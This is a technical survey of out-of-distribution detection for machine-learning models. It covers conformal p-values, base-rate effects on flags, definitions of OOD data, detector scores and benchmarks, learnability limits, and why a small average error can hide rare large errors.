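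Combining p-values from many inputs also requires care, because they all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, a standard way to test whether a group contains any outliers, assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when the test set is three times the size of the calibration set and both are large, a Fisher test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 20.5%.

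Conformal p-values do not guarantee power. If the score is a random number unrelated to the input, the p-values are still valid, but a 5% threshold flags about 5% of ordinary inputs and 5% of foreign ones. If the score is the training density in the example with N(0, 0.1²), the test still controls the false alarm rate but detects almost no foreign inputs. Choosing a score that gives high power again requires some idea of what foreign inputs look like.

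### What a flag means when foreign inputs are rare

When foreign inputs are rare, most of the inputs a detector flags can be ordinary, even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose one input in 10,000 is foreign, and a detector catches every foreign input but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million inputs, it flags all 100 foreign ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Only 100 of the 10,099 flagged inputs, or about 1%, are foreign.

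Zhang and Wischik give the general formula. If a fraction α of inputs is foreign and the likelihood ratio of the evidence is LR, the probability that an input is foreign is

1 / (1 + (1 − α)/(α × LR)).

In the example, a flag is 100 times as likely for a foreign input as for an ordinary one, so LR is 100. With α = 0.0001, the formula gives a probability of about 1% that a flagged input is foreign. If one input in ten were foreign, that probability would be about 92% with the same detector.

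Bates and colleagues give the example of a system that flags financial transactions as possible fraud, where each false alarm may require someone to review the transaction and perhaps contact the customer. They show that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg method, applied to conformal p-values, can limit the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs, though again only on average over calibration sets.

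Keeping that share low requires a lot of data when foreign inputs are rare. For 90% of flags to be correct in the example, the detector could flag only about 11 ordinary inputs in a million, or about 1 in 90,000. The smallest possible conformal p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1), so reaching that false alarm rate would take about 90,000 calibration inputs, even if the score separated the two kinds of input perfectly. The user would also need to estimate how common foreign inputs are, and can't do so from the training set, which by definition contains none.

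## What do out-of-distribution detectors decide in practice?

An OOD detector scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. A single input is rarely enough to determine which process produced it, so the score has to rely on a proxy, such as a classifier's confidence or the input's distance from the training data. Whether a flag is correct depends on what the designer means by "out-of-distribution", and researchers disagree about the definition.

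### Four meanings of the term

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, under which data are out-of-distribution (OOD) if their distribution differs from the training distribution. They warn that researchers use the term ambiguously, so people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when their results hold only in limited cases. For example, if a model is trained on a clinic's records from last month, next month's records are OOD because the patients will be slightly older or younger on average. Static from a broken scanner is also OOD, and a model that handles the new records may fail on it.

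Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data. The table illustrates each with a possible test set for a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs.

| Type | Possible test set |
|---|---|
| Transformed distribution | Blurred or darkened copies of such photographs |
| Related distribution | Cats and dogs photographed in another country |
| Complement distribution | Photographs of anything except cats and dogs |
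| Synthetic distribution | Artificial images, such as a cat's outline filled with a dog's fur |

A classifier should still label a blurred cat as a cat, but it should flag an aeroplane, which fits neither of the two labels. Farquhar and Gal therefore provide a template for researchers to state which shifts their work considers. A paper that tested only blurred images would then claim robustness to blur rather than to OOD data in general.

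Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide out-of-distribution texts into those with a background shift, such as a new style, and those with a semantic shift, such as a new category. They compared 14 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets and found that confidence-based and density-based detectors behaved differently on the two kinds of shift.

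### How detectors compute a score

Most detectors use a neural network that has already learned to classify familiar inputs. The network converts an input into a list of numbers called features, then converts the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the only classes are cat and dog, and their logits are 4 and 0, the probability of cat is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 98%.

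The simplest detector flags an input when its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability the network assigns to any label, is low. Other detectors use the largest logit, the entropy of the probabilities, or an "energy" score that combines all the logits. These scores measure how clearly the network prefers one label, not a geometric or statistical property of the input. In a network with two labels, an image unlike anything in the training set can still produce logits of 4 and 0, which give an MSP of about 0.98.

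Distance-based detectors compare the input's features with those of the training set. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

D²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where e(x) is the row of features for input x, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. Differences count for less in directions where the features vary more. For example, if two independent features have variances of 1 and 100, a difference of 10 adds 100 to D² in the first feature but only 1 in the second.

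This is a geometric test, though it uses ellipsoids in a learned feature space instead of the convex hull. With a single class and n training points, D² is equivalent to leverage, since h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1). The test has a statistical meaning only if the features are normally distributed around each class mean, because D² then determines the density. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training point, and *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines both distances in one score.

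Generative detectors fit a model of the training distribution and flag inputs with low density. This criterion is statistical, but it depends only on the training distribution, not on any other distribution the input might have come from. That is one reason it can fail, as it did when Glow assigned high density to images of house numbers.

### How researchers measure performance

Two measures dominate the field. One is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, which is the share of foreign inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. A "positive" here is an accepted input, so FPR@95 is one minus the detector's power at a 5% false alarm rate. A detector that flagged inputs at random would have an FPR@95 of 95%.

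The other measure, AUROC, covers all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, and it equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen foreign input as more foreign than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

Both measures depend on the foreign data used in the test. Suppose ordinary data follow N(0, 1), and a detector flags high values.

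| Foreign data | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| N(0.5, 1) | 0.64 | 87% |
| N(2, 1) | 0.92 | 36% |
| N(−2, 1) | 0.08 | over 99.9% |

The detector and its threshold are the same in every row. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, points out that there are infinitely many possible foreign inputs, so any evaluation has to use a chosen dataset to represent them.

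Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, on three foreign image datasets. With the MSP score, its FPR@95 was 66% for Textures (surface patterns), 70% for iNaturalist (plants and animals) and 77% for ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the network's 1,000 categories). Neither measure depends on how rare foreign inputs are in use, so a detector that does well on both can still produce mostly false alarms.

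### A cat-and-dog classifier and an aeroplane

Li and colleagues argue that these results arise because training encourages a classifier to learn only features that separate its own classes. Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs by the cats' pointed ears, and an aeroplane's tail fin produces the same features as a pointed ear. The network will then classify the aeroplane as a cat with high confidence. A distance-based detector will also accept the aeroplane, because its features are close to those of cats.

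To test this, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs then gave an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

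Li and colleagues estimated how well any detector could do with the features of larger ImageNet networks. They trained a linear classifier to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images, which a real detector can't do because it has no out-of-distribution examples to train on. Even this classifier made errors on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, but they have shown this only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do better.

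A detector based on distance can also miss a difference that the features contain. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, and foreign inputs differ from ordinary ones by 3 standard deviations in one of them. At a 5% false alarm rate, a test of that feature alone catches about 85% of foreign inputs. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 512 features. It averages 512 for ordinary inputs and 521 for foreign ones, with a standard deviation of about 32. A test of this distance therefore catches only about 9% of foreign inputs at the same false alarm rate.

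Li and colleagues found this effect. When they used foreign images to choose how many directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse for others, so choosing them required knowing in advance what the foreign inputs would be.

Confidence scores fail in two ways. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so networks give them low confidence even though they come from the training distribution. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also gave high confidence to many pictures of striped patterns, and the scores separated these from ordinary images no better than chance.

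Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, meaning that detectors set to flag 5% of ordinary inputs missed about two-thirds of foreign ones. They flagged the remaining 33.5%, so a flag was 6.7 times as likely for a foreign input as for an ordinary one. The scores therefore carry some information about origin.

### Proposed fixes

Li and colleagues examined several proposed improvements and judged all of them insufficient:

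- **Combining confidence and distance.** This helped some networks on Textures, but not consistently on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If foreign and familiar inputs have the same features, they also have the same logits, and combining the two scores can't separate them.
- **Outlier exposure.** This method trains the network to be unsure about a set of foreign images. It improved the detection of most new categories, though not of MNIST digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories in altered or differently sourced images.
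- **Uncertainty about the model.** Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much the training data leave open about the network's parameters. With unlimited training data, this uncertainty disappears, but foreign inputs don't.
- **An extra class for everything else.** The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.
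- **Larger networks and more data.** These reliably improved detection. But even the largest network tested, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data, had more than 5% "irreducible" error on ImageNet-OOD.

The improvement with scale weakens the argument somewhat, because a network trained on varied data often learns features that distinguish foreign inputs even though a classifier doesn't need them. But the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken, so some of the improvement may be due to their having already been trained on the "foreign" images.

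Generative models don't solve the problem either. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary data follow N(0, 1) and foreign data follow N(2, 1). A perfect model of the ordinary data assigns low density to values far from zero in either direction, and flagging those values gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, assigns lower density to higher values, and its AUROC approaches 0.92, the best possible for these two distributions.

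### Flagging likely errors instead

The case for confidence scores is stronger when they are used to warn of errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, contrast the older goal of detecting new classes with failure detection, which some researchers now favour. A failure detector should flag an ambiguous photograph that resembles the training data, but not an unfamiliar one that the network classifies correctly.

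Even a perfect OOD detector can miss most of a classifier's errors. Suppose 5% of a hospital's scans come from a new scanner, and a classifier is wrong on 10% of ordinary scans and 15% of new ones. In 1,000 scans, we expect 95 errors on ordinary scans and 7.5 on new ones. A perfect detector would flag all 50 new scans but catch only about 7% of the errors. Flagging low-confidence predictions could catch more, because they are more likely to be wrong. If the classifier is well calibrated, 40% of its predictions with 60% confidence are wrong.

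This doesn't help with the aeroplane, which the cat-and-dog classifier confidently mislabels. A classifier that is calibrated on familiar data also may not be calibrated on unfamiliar data. Confidence is therefore more useful for finding errors caused by ambiguity than errors caused by new kinds of input.

The evidence for distance scores is mixed. Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance from the training data predicted errors on ordinary test images. But *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes classifiers that were trained on altered synthetic radar images and then tested on unaltered synthetic images, real radar images, non-radar images, and random noise. The detector's score for how unusual a dataset was did not correlate well with the classifiers' performance on that dataset. Yang and colleagues also report that detectors are more sensitive to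 covariate shift than to new categories. A detector may therefore flag a change of style that doesn't affect the correct label, and miss an object that fits none of the classifier's labels.

Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a shift or keep working despite it. Designers often build networks whose output stays the same when an image is noisy or the object in it has moved. The more stable the output is, the harder it is to detect these changes from it.

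### When is detection possible at all?

Li and colleagues call for actual out-of-distribution detection methods, which would estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. That probability depends on the likelihood ratio, so the designer has to assume something about the other distribution.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied which assumptions are enough. In this kind of analysis, an algorithm sees only draws from the training distribution. In use, a fraction α of inputs comes from a foreign distribution, and the risk is the probability of a wrong verdict:

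risk = (1 − α) × (share of ordinary inputs flagged) + α × (share of foreign inputs accepted).

The algorithm is given the set of possible pairs of training and foreign distributions, but not the actual pair. Detection is learnable if, for every possible pair, enough training data bring the risk arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk, with probability arbitrarily close to one.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) summarises and extends the results. Fang and colleagues proved that detection isn't learnable if the two distributions overlap, α is unknown, and the algorithm can choose from a large enough class of rules. The best decision for an input in the overlap depends on α, the share of inputs that are foreign. For example, if ordinary data follow N(0, 1) and foreign data follow N(0.5, 1), flagging a value of 2 is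 right only if more than about 29% of inputs are foreign, and you can't tell from the training set whether they are.

Detection can be impossible even if the supports don't overlap. Suppose there are 2N equally common kinds of ordinary input and N equally common kinds of foreign input, and the training set contains N inputs. At least N ordinary kinds are then missing from the training set, and the algorithm can't distinguish them from the foreign kinds. If it accepts every kind it hasn't seen, it accepts all foreign inputs, and the risk is α. If it flags every kind it hasn't seen, it flags at least half of ordinary inputs, and the risk is at least (1 − α)/2.

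Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, when the possibilities are broad enough, no algorithm with a fixed sample size can guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of these two numbers. If at most a third of inputs are foreign, the smaller number is α, which a detector can achieve by never flagging anything. Letting the algorithm collect as much data as it needs hardly helps. If we know only that the supports are disjoint, no algorithm can guarantee a risk below α(1 − α). With 10% foreign inputs, this bound is 9%, compared with a risk of 10% for never flagging.

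Stronger assumptions make detection possible. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size works for every pair of distributions, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size needed can depend on the pair. All the cases in the table assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
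| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | If the training support has a known maximum size |
| One of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the training support has a known maximum size |
| Convex training support | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
| Convex training support and a training density | Yes | No, with two or more features |

If a gap wider than τ separates the supports, a detector that accepts only the points within τ of a training point will never accept a foreign input, and it will flag fewer ordinary inputs as the training set grows. Suppose the training support can be divided into K cells so small that no two points in a cell are more than τ apart. The detector then flags an ordinary input only if its cell contains no training point. With n training points, this happens with probability at most K/(en), where e is about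 2.72, and this bound gives a sample size sufficient to keep such errors below a chosen rate.

Suppose the support fits in a cube with sides of 10τ. With two features, 225 cells are enough to cover it, and about 8,300 training points keep false alarms below 1%. With ten features, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁵ cells and 4 × 10¹⁶ training points. These numbers are upper limits, and real data may occupy few of the cells, but the guarantee becomes weak with many features.

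A smooth density can't rise suddenly, so if the foreign density is smooth and equals zero at the training points, it must be small nearby. Accepting small regions around those points is then fairly safe. If the training density is also smooth, a detector can accept the regions where that density is high. A density threshold therefore works under these assumptions, even though it fails in general.

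If the support of the training distribution is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training set. If the out-of-distribution support is disjoint from it, every point in the hull is in-distribution, so a detector can accept points inside the hull and flag the rest. With one feature, this detector flags an average of 2/(n + 1) of ordinary inputs, where n is the number of training points, so 199 points give a 1% false alarm rate. With two features, it can flag nearly all ordinary inputs. Suppose nearly all vehicles are on a circular ring road and a few are spread over the city inside it. The support is the whole disc, which is convex, but almost every new vehicle on the road lies outside the hull of any finite training set.

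This example can't occur if the distribution has a density on the plane, because a curve then has zero probability. But for data spread evenly over a 30-dimensional ball, the detector would still need about 10²⁰ training points to accept half of ordinary inputs, according to the approximate formula for the hull's volume.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work better in practice than the impossibility results imply because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and foreign inputs. Their analysis also requires an algorithm to succeed in the worst case, while benchmarks test only a few cases. A user who relies on a gap still has to assume that it will separate future foreign inputs from familiar ones.

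### Language models

Developers of large language models rarely publish the full contents of their training sets, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a training set included a given text or many like it. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) says that a mathematical characterisation of OOD data for natural language "remains elusive".

A model can also have several training distributions. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model that others had trained on texts from many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they tried to detect sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, the FPR@95 was 95% to 96%, no better than random flagging. For QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia, their table gives 83% to 88%, although the main text says above 92%. Both datasets differed from the data used in the final stage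 of BART's training. But BART had earlier learned from a large body of general text, which may have included similar sentences, so whether the datasets were OOD depends on which stage we mean.

One solution is to train a model from scratch on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain almost no typos. The researchers then added one typo to each of a chosen percentage of words to control the size of the shift. This gives "out-of-distribution" a clear meaning, but only for a small model. The paper also treats jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, as a form of OOD input. That is harder to verify for a widely used model, because its developer may have trained it on jailbreaks.

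Another solution is to measure overlap with public training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, uses unusual cases from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. These include objects that aren't the main subject of the picture. *OODBench* estimates, with 95% confidence, that for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlap by at most 5% with the unusual cases from COCO's training images. However, the benchmark's test images come from a separate part of COCO, and the argument about closed models relies on the results for open ones. Low overlap also can't establish that the images are OOD, because a new sample from the training distribution may have no close match in the training set either.

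*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that for language models the relevant distribution includes the prompt style, the available tools, the goal and the rule for scoring answers, as well as the input text. For example, a model might solve an arithmetic problem in a chat but fail when it has to enter the same numbers into a spreadsheet. A model can therefore look robust on a benchmark that resembles its pretraining data but fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes.

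The distribution can also depend on the model. If a model carries out a task in several steps, each action affects its next input, so a small change in its behaviour can lead to inputs that no earlier test included. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares checking such a system to monitoring a changing process, rather than to certifying a fixed classifier once.

A company that uses a language model can do some of this monitoring without access to the training data. It can use the prompts from a month when the model worked well as a reference sample and check whether this month's prompts have the same distribution. A difference would mean that earlier test results may no longer apply, whether or not the new prompts resemble anything in the training data.

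## What can a small average error hide inside the training distribution?

A model can have a very small average error over the training distribution and still be badly wrong on some inputs from it, because rare inputs barely affect the average. These inputs can occur without any distribution shift, and they may lie well inside the convex hull of the training set. How large the errors can be depends on the number of features and on what we can assume about the function the model is learning.

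### Average error and largest error

Let f(x) be the correct answer for an input x and g(x) the model's prediction. The L2 error is the square root of the average squared error,

‖f − g‖₂ = √E[(f(X) − g(X))²],

where X is a random draw from the training distribution. The uniform error is the largest error anywhere in a stated region, such as the support:

‖f − g‖∞ = max |f(x) − g(x)|.

The L2 error can't exceed the uniform error over the support, because an average can't exceed the largest value. But a small L2 error doesn't imply a small uniform error. Suppose a model is wrong by M on a set of inputs with probability p and exactly right on all the others. Its average squared error is M²p, so its L2 error is M√p. An error of 1 on one input in a million gives an L2 error of 0.001, and so does an error of 10 on one input in 100 million. The average absolute error, Mp, is even smaller, at 0.000001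 in the first case.

A small average error limits the error within any group of inputs, but the limit is looser for rarer groups. If the L2 error is ε, the root-mean-square error within a group that has probability p is at most ε/√p. For an L2 error of 0.001, this limit is about 0.003 for a group that makes up a tenth of all inputs and 1 for a group that makes up a millionth.

### A failure in the middle of the data

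In high dimensions, a region can look large but have almost no probability. Suppose the training data are uniform in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, and a model is off by 1 everywhere within 0.9 of the centre and exactly right elsewhere. The inner ball has nine-tenths of the full radius but only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of the volume, so the model's L2 error is about 0.005.

A test set could easily miss this failure. With 10,000 random test points, there is a 77% chance that none lands in the inner ball, in which case the measured error is zero. Of a million test points, about 27 would land there. But if the model failed only within 0.8 of the centre, there would be a 99.98% chance that none of the million points landed in the failing region.

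The inner ball is deep inside the support, and its centre is the easiest point for the convex hull of the training set to enclose. Hayakawa and colleagues' bounds imply that the hull of a million training points almost certainly encloses any given point within 0.3 of the centre, so predictions there are interpolations. A model that was wrong by 1 throughout that region and correct elsewhere would have an L2 error of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. The hull doesn't cover the whole inner ball, though. The training set would need more than 10³⁷ points to have an even chance of enclosing a given point 0.9 from the centre.

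### When smoothness helps

In this example, the model's error jumps from 1 to 0 at a sharp boundary. If the error can only change gradually, a large error at one point implies fairly large errors around it, and these raise the average.

To make this precise, suppose the error e(x) = |f(x) − g(x)| is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that it changes by at most L times the distance between two points. Let M be the largest error, and suppose it occurs at x₀. Within a distance of M/(2L) of x₀, the error is at least M/2. A ball of that radius in d dimensions has volume V(M/2L)ᵈ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the training density is at least c throughout this small ball, then the L2 error ε satisfies

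ε² ≥ (M/2)² × cV(M/2L)ᵈ.

Solving for M gives

M ≤ K × ε^(2/(d+2)), where K = 2(Lᵈ/(cV))^(1/(d+2)).

The uniform error is therefore at most a constant times ε^(2/(d+2)), where ε is the L2 error and d is the number of features. The exponent shrinks towards zero as d grows. The table shows the factor ε^(2/(d+2)) for an L2 error of 0.001, and the L2 error needed to reduce the factor to 0.1.

| Features (d) | Factor for an L2 error of 0.001 | L2 error for a factor of 0.1 |
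|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 0.87 | 10⁻⁵¹ |

With 100 features, reducing the L2 error from 1 to 0.001 lowers the bound on the maximum error by only 13%, so the bound is useless in practice. A better proof wouldn't tighten it much, because in the 100-dimensional ball, an error that falls linearly from 0.95 at the centre to zero at a distance of 0.95 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an L2 error of about 0.001.

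The bound also requires a value for L, which depends on the unknown function f as well as on the model. It is weakest in the parts of the support where the training density c is lowest.

### Neural networks can contain narrow spikes

Trained networks show the same gap between average and uniform error even with one input feature. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). The network's average absolute error was 0.0028, but its uniform error was 0.19, about 68 times as large.

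They then asked how many samples any algorithm would need to guarantee a small uniform error, if all it knows is that the true function is itself a neural network of a certain size. They considered ReLU networks, whose layers compute weighted sums of their inputs and replace negative results with zero. Suppose the network has d inputs and L layers of width up to 3d, and no coefficient is larger than c in absolute value. To guarantee a uniform error of at most 1/1024 for every such network, an algorithm needs at least

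2ᵈ × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. This number grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the depth. Berner and colleagues point out that with d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, it already exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The formula gives about 10¹⁶⁰, although a network of that size has only about 11,000 coefficients.

The proof relies on functions that are zero everywhere except for one narrow bump, which these networks can represent. If the input space is divided into more small cells than there are samples, at least one cell contains no sample, and the true function might have a bump there. The samples are all zero whether or not the bump exists, so the algorithm must give the same answer in both cases, and in at least one of them its error is at least half the bump's height. Neither choosing each sample based on earlier ones nor choosing samples at random avoids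 the bound.

For the L2 error, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with d, because a bump in one tiny cell hardly changes the average. This result covers only the amount of data, and finding the best-fitting network may be computationally infeasible even with enough samples.

Smoothness makes uniform recovery possible in principle, but only with many samples. Berner and colleagues show that every network in their class is Lipschitz, with a constant that depends on its size and coefficients. An algorithm can therefore sample the whole input space finely and assume that the function changes little between samples. This requires a number of samples of the form (C/ε)ᵈ, which is also exponential in d. Stricter limits on the coefficients reduce this number, but it can still grow exponentially with d when the required error is very small.

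Berner and colleagues also ran 8,640 experiments in which one network learned from samples of another, with one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. The uniform errors were clearly larger than the average ones, and with one input the uniform errors seemed to stop shrinking as the number of samples grew. In one example with 100 samples, the L2 error was 0.00039 and the uniform error was 0.0027. Spikes in the true function between the samples caused this gap, much as in the proof.

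A factor of seven is mild compared with the theorem's result, which describes the worst function in the class. The experiments also used too few inputs to test how the problem grows with dimension. But they measured the uniform error as the largest error over a set of random evaluation points, so they may have missed narrower spikes. Berner and colleagues leave open whether such failures are typical. Their theorem covers only ReLU networks and assumes that the algorithm has no other information about the true function.

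### Functions that can't hide a spike

Extra knowledge about the true function can make uniform recovery tractable. In the simplest example in Berner and colleagues' paper, the function is a polynomial in one variable with degree less than m, so m exact samples at different points determine it everywhere. Similar results hold for polynomials in many variables with few terms, and for some classes of smooth functions called reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces.

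For linear functions, the L2 error does control the uniform error. Dong and Ma (2023), in *Toward L∞ Recovery of Nonlinear Functions*, give the inequality

‖f − g‖∞ ≤ R × λ^(−1/2) × ‖f − g‖₂,

where R is the greatest distance of any input from the origin, and λ is the smallest average squared value of the data along any direction. For uniform data in the 100-dimensional unit ball, R is 1 and λ is 1/102, so the uniform error is at most about 10 times the L2 error. An L2 error of 0.001 then guarantees a uniform error of about 0.01, whereas an error function that is only Lipschitz could reach 0.95. A linear error can't be large near the centre and vanish towards the edge. But if the data hardly vary in some direction, λ is close to zero and the guarantee is weak even for linear functions.

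Restricting a polynomial's degree has a similar effect. Van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026) study functions of n yes-or-no choices, each coded as 1 or −1, in *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*. Any such function can be written as a sum of products of the choices, and its degree is the largest number of choices multiplied together in one term. A function that equals 1 for a single combination and 0 for the other 2ⁿ − 1 has degree n, so a low limit on the degree rules out such a spike. Without a restriction, an algorithm would have to check all 2ⁿ combinations to be sure of finding the best one.

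The table gives the approximate number of samples needed for a small uniform error, leaving out factors that depend on the noise level, the required accuracy and the confidence. The degree limit d is fixed, and s is at most n.

| Known restriction | Exact samples | Noisy samples |
|---|---|---|
| Degree at most d | nᵈ | nᵈ⁺¹ |
| At most s terms | ns, up to logarithmic factors | ns² |

With n = 100 choices and a maximum degree of 2, for example, the polynomial has up to 5,051 terms, and a deterministic algorithm needs exactly that many noise-free samples. Earlier work showed that for a small L2 error, the number of samples needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. Uniform accuracy therefore takes many more samples than average accuracy for these functions, but the number doesn't grow exponentially with n.

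Dong and Ma instead assume that the true function is random. Their inputs lie on a sphere, where any ordinary function is a sum of components called spherical harmonics, which play the same role as sine waves on a line. Higher-degree components vary more finely. In the worst case, a component of degree 10 in 100 dimensions can have a peak about 6.5 million times its L2 size. If the function comes from a Gaussian random field (a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly normal), the ratio of peak to L2 size is very likely to be at most a constant times d√ln k, where d is the dimension and k the degree. For degree 10 in 100 dimensions, d√ln k is about 150.

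Dong and Ma use this result to prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough for a small uniform error if the finer components shrink fast enough. For a worst-case function whose components shrink at a comparable rate, no polynomial number is enough. The guarantee therefore covers almost all functions of this random kind, but nobody can confirm from the samples alone that the true function isn't one of the exceptions.

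### Searching for the best input

Rare errors matter more when someone uses a model to search for the input with the best predicted outcome. If the model greatly overrates even one input, the search may select it. Suppose a surrogate (a fast model that stands in for an expensive calculation or experiment) scores combinations of 100 yes-or-no choices, and every combination's true value lies between −1 and 1. If it scores every combination exactly except one of the worst, which has a true value of −1 but gets a score of 2, its L2 error is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A thorough search will still select that combination.

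If a surrogate has a uniform error bound, meaning that it is within ε of the true function everywhere, then the input that maximizes the surrogate has a true value at most 2ε below the best possible. The surrogate overestimates the value of the chosen input by at most ε and underestimates the value of the best input by at most ε.

van Doornmalen and colleagues show that even a surrogate without spikes can mislead a search. The true function in their example is the average of n choices, and the surrogate subtracts ε/√n times their sum, which gives it an L2 error of ε. With 40,000 choices and an L2 error of 0.01, the surrogate is exactly the negative of the true function. Its best input is therefore the true function's worst. An L2 error of 0.01 sounds small for a function that ranges from −1 to 1, but the average of 40,000 random choices is typically within about 0.005 of zero. Predicting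 zero every time would have half the surrogate's L2 error, so comparing the two would reveal this problem. The same comparison wouldn't reveal a single overrated combination.

A classifier can also pass a very large random test while making errors that a search could find. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random samples, which gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in 10 million. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that passed inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one along most of its axes, so some points on the spheres were on the wrong side. Davis concludes that a function that is right on almost all natural inputs isn't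 safe to use as a guide for an enormous search over unnatural ones.

Designers can search for the errors in advance. In *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, Bemporad (2026) fits a surrogate by minimising its largest error instead of its average error. The method repeatedly searches for the input where the surrogate is most wrong, adds it to the training set, and fits the surrogate again. The designer must be able to evaluate the target function at any input, which is usually possible for a simulation but not for medical records. Berner and colleagues' lower bound also applies to samples chosen this way, so with many input variables the search can't be reliable for every function.

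### Estimating the largest error from a test set

The largest error in a test set can understate the uniform error. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, note that after N random tests, the next error exceeds all the earlier ones with probability 1/(N + 1). The same rank argument gives the chance that a new value falls outside a sample's range, except that here only the upper end counts. After 100,000 tests, the expected number of errors larger than any in the test set is about 10 in the next million predictions. The test set's maximum doesn't show how much larger they might be.

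Markov's inequality gives a cautious upper limit of ε²/M² on the share of inputs with an error above M, where ε is the L2 error. Junike and Oesting apply this to a network that other researchers had trained to price financial options, with an average squared error of 1.65 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of mispricing a contract by more than a third of a US cent is then at most 0.15%, so a million contracts could still include about 1,500 such errors.

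They get a sharper estimate from extreme value theory, which describes the upper tail of a distribution. For errors above a high threshold u, the theory gives the approximation

P(error > x, given error > u) ≈ (1 − (x − u)/(x\* − u))ᵃ,

where x\* is the largest possible error and a is a positive number. They estimate both from the largest errors in the test set.

To check the method, they trained a network on 100,000 examples to price another kind of option from five inputs, then tested it on 100 test sets of 100,000 examples each. Using one test set at a time, they estimated that the error would exceed a third of a cent in 0.26% of cases, with a margin of 0.03 percentage points. The actual share across all the test sets was 0.25%. The estimates were accurate for errors that occurred in at least about 0.01% of cases, but unreliable for rarer ones because x\* was uncertain.

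In a test set of 100,000, 0.01% is only 10 examples, so the method fails at about the point where few test examples remain. It also assumes that the tail of the error distribution follows the same pattern beyond the errors in the test set. A separate spike in the error that no test point hits doesn't affect the estimate, and it can be much higher than the estimated maximum. Extreme value theory is useful for estimating how often moderately rare errors occur, but it can't certify a model's uniform error.

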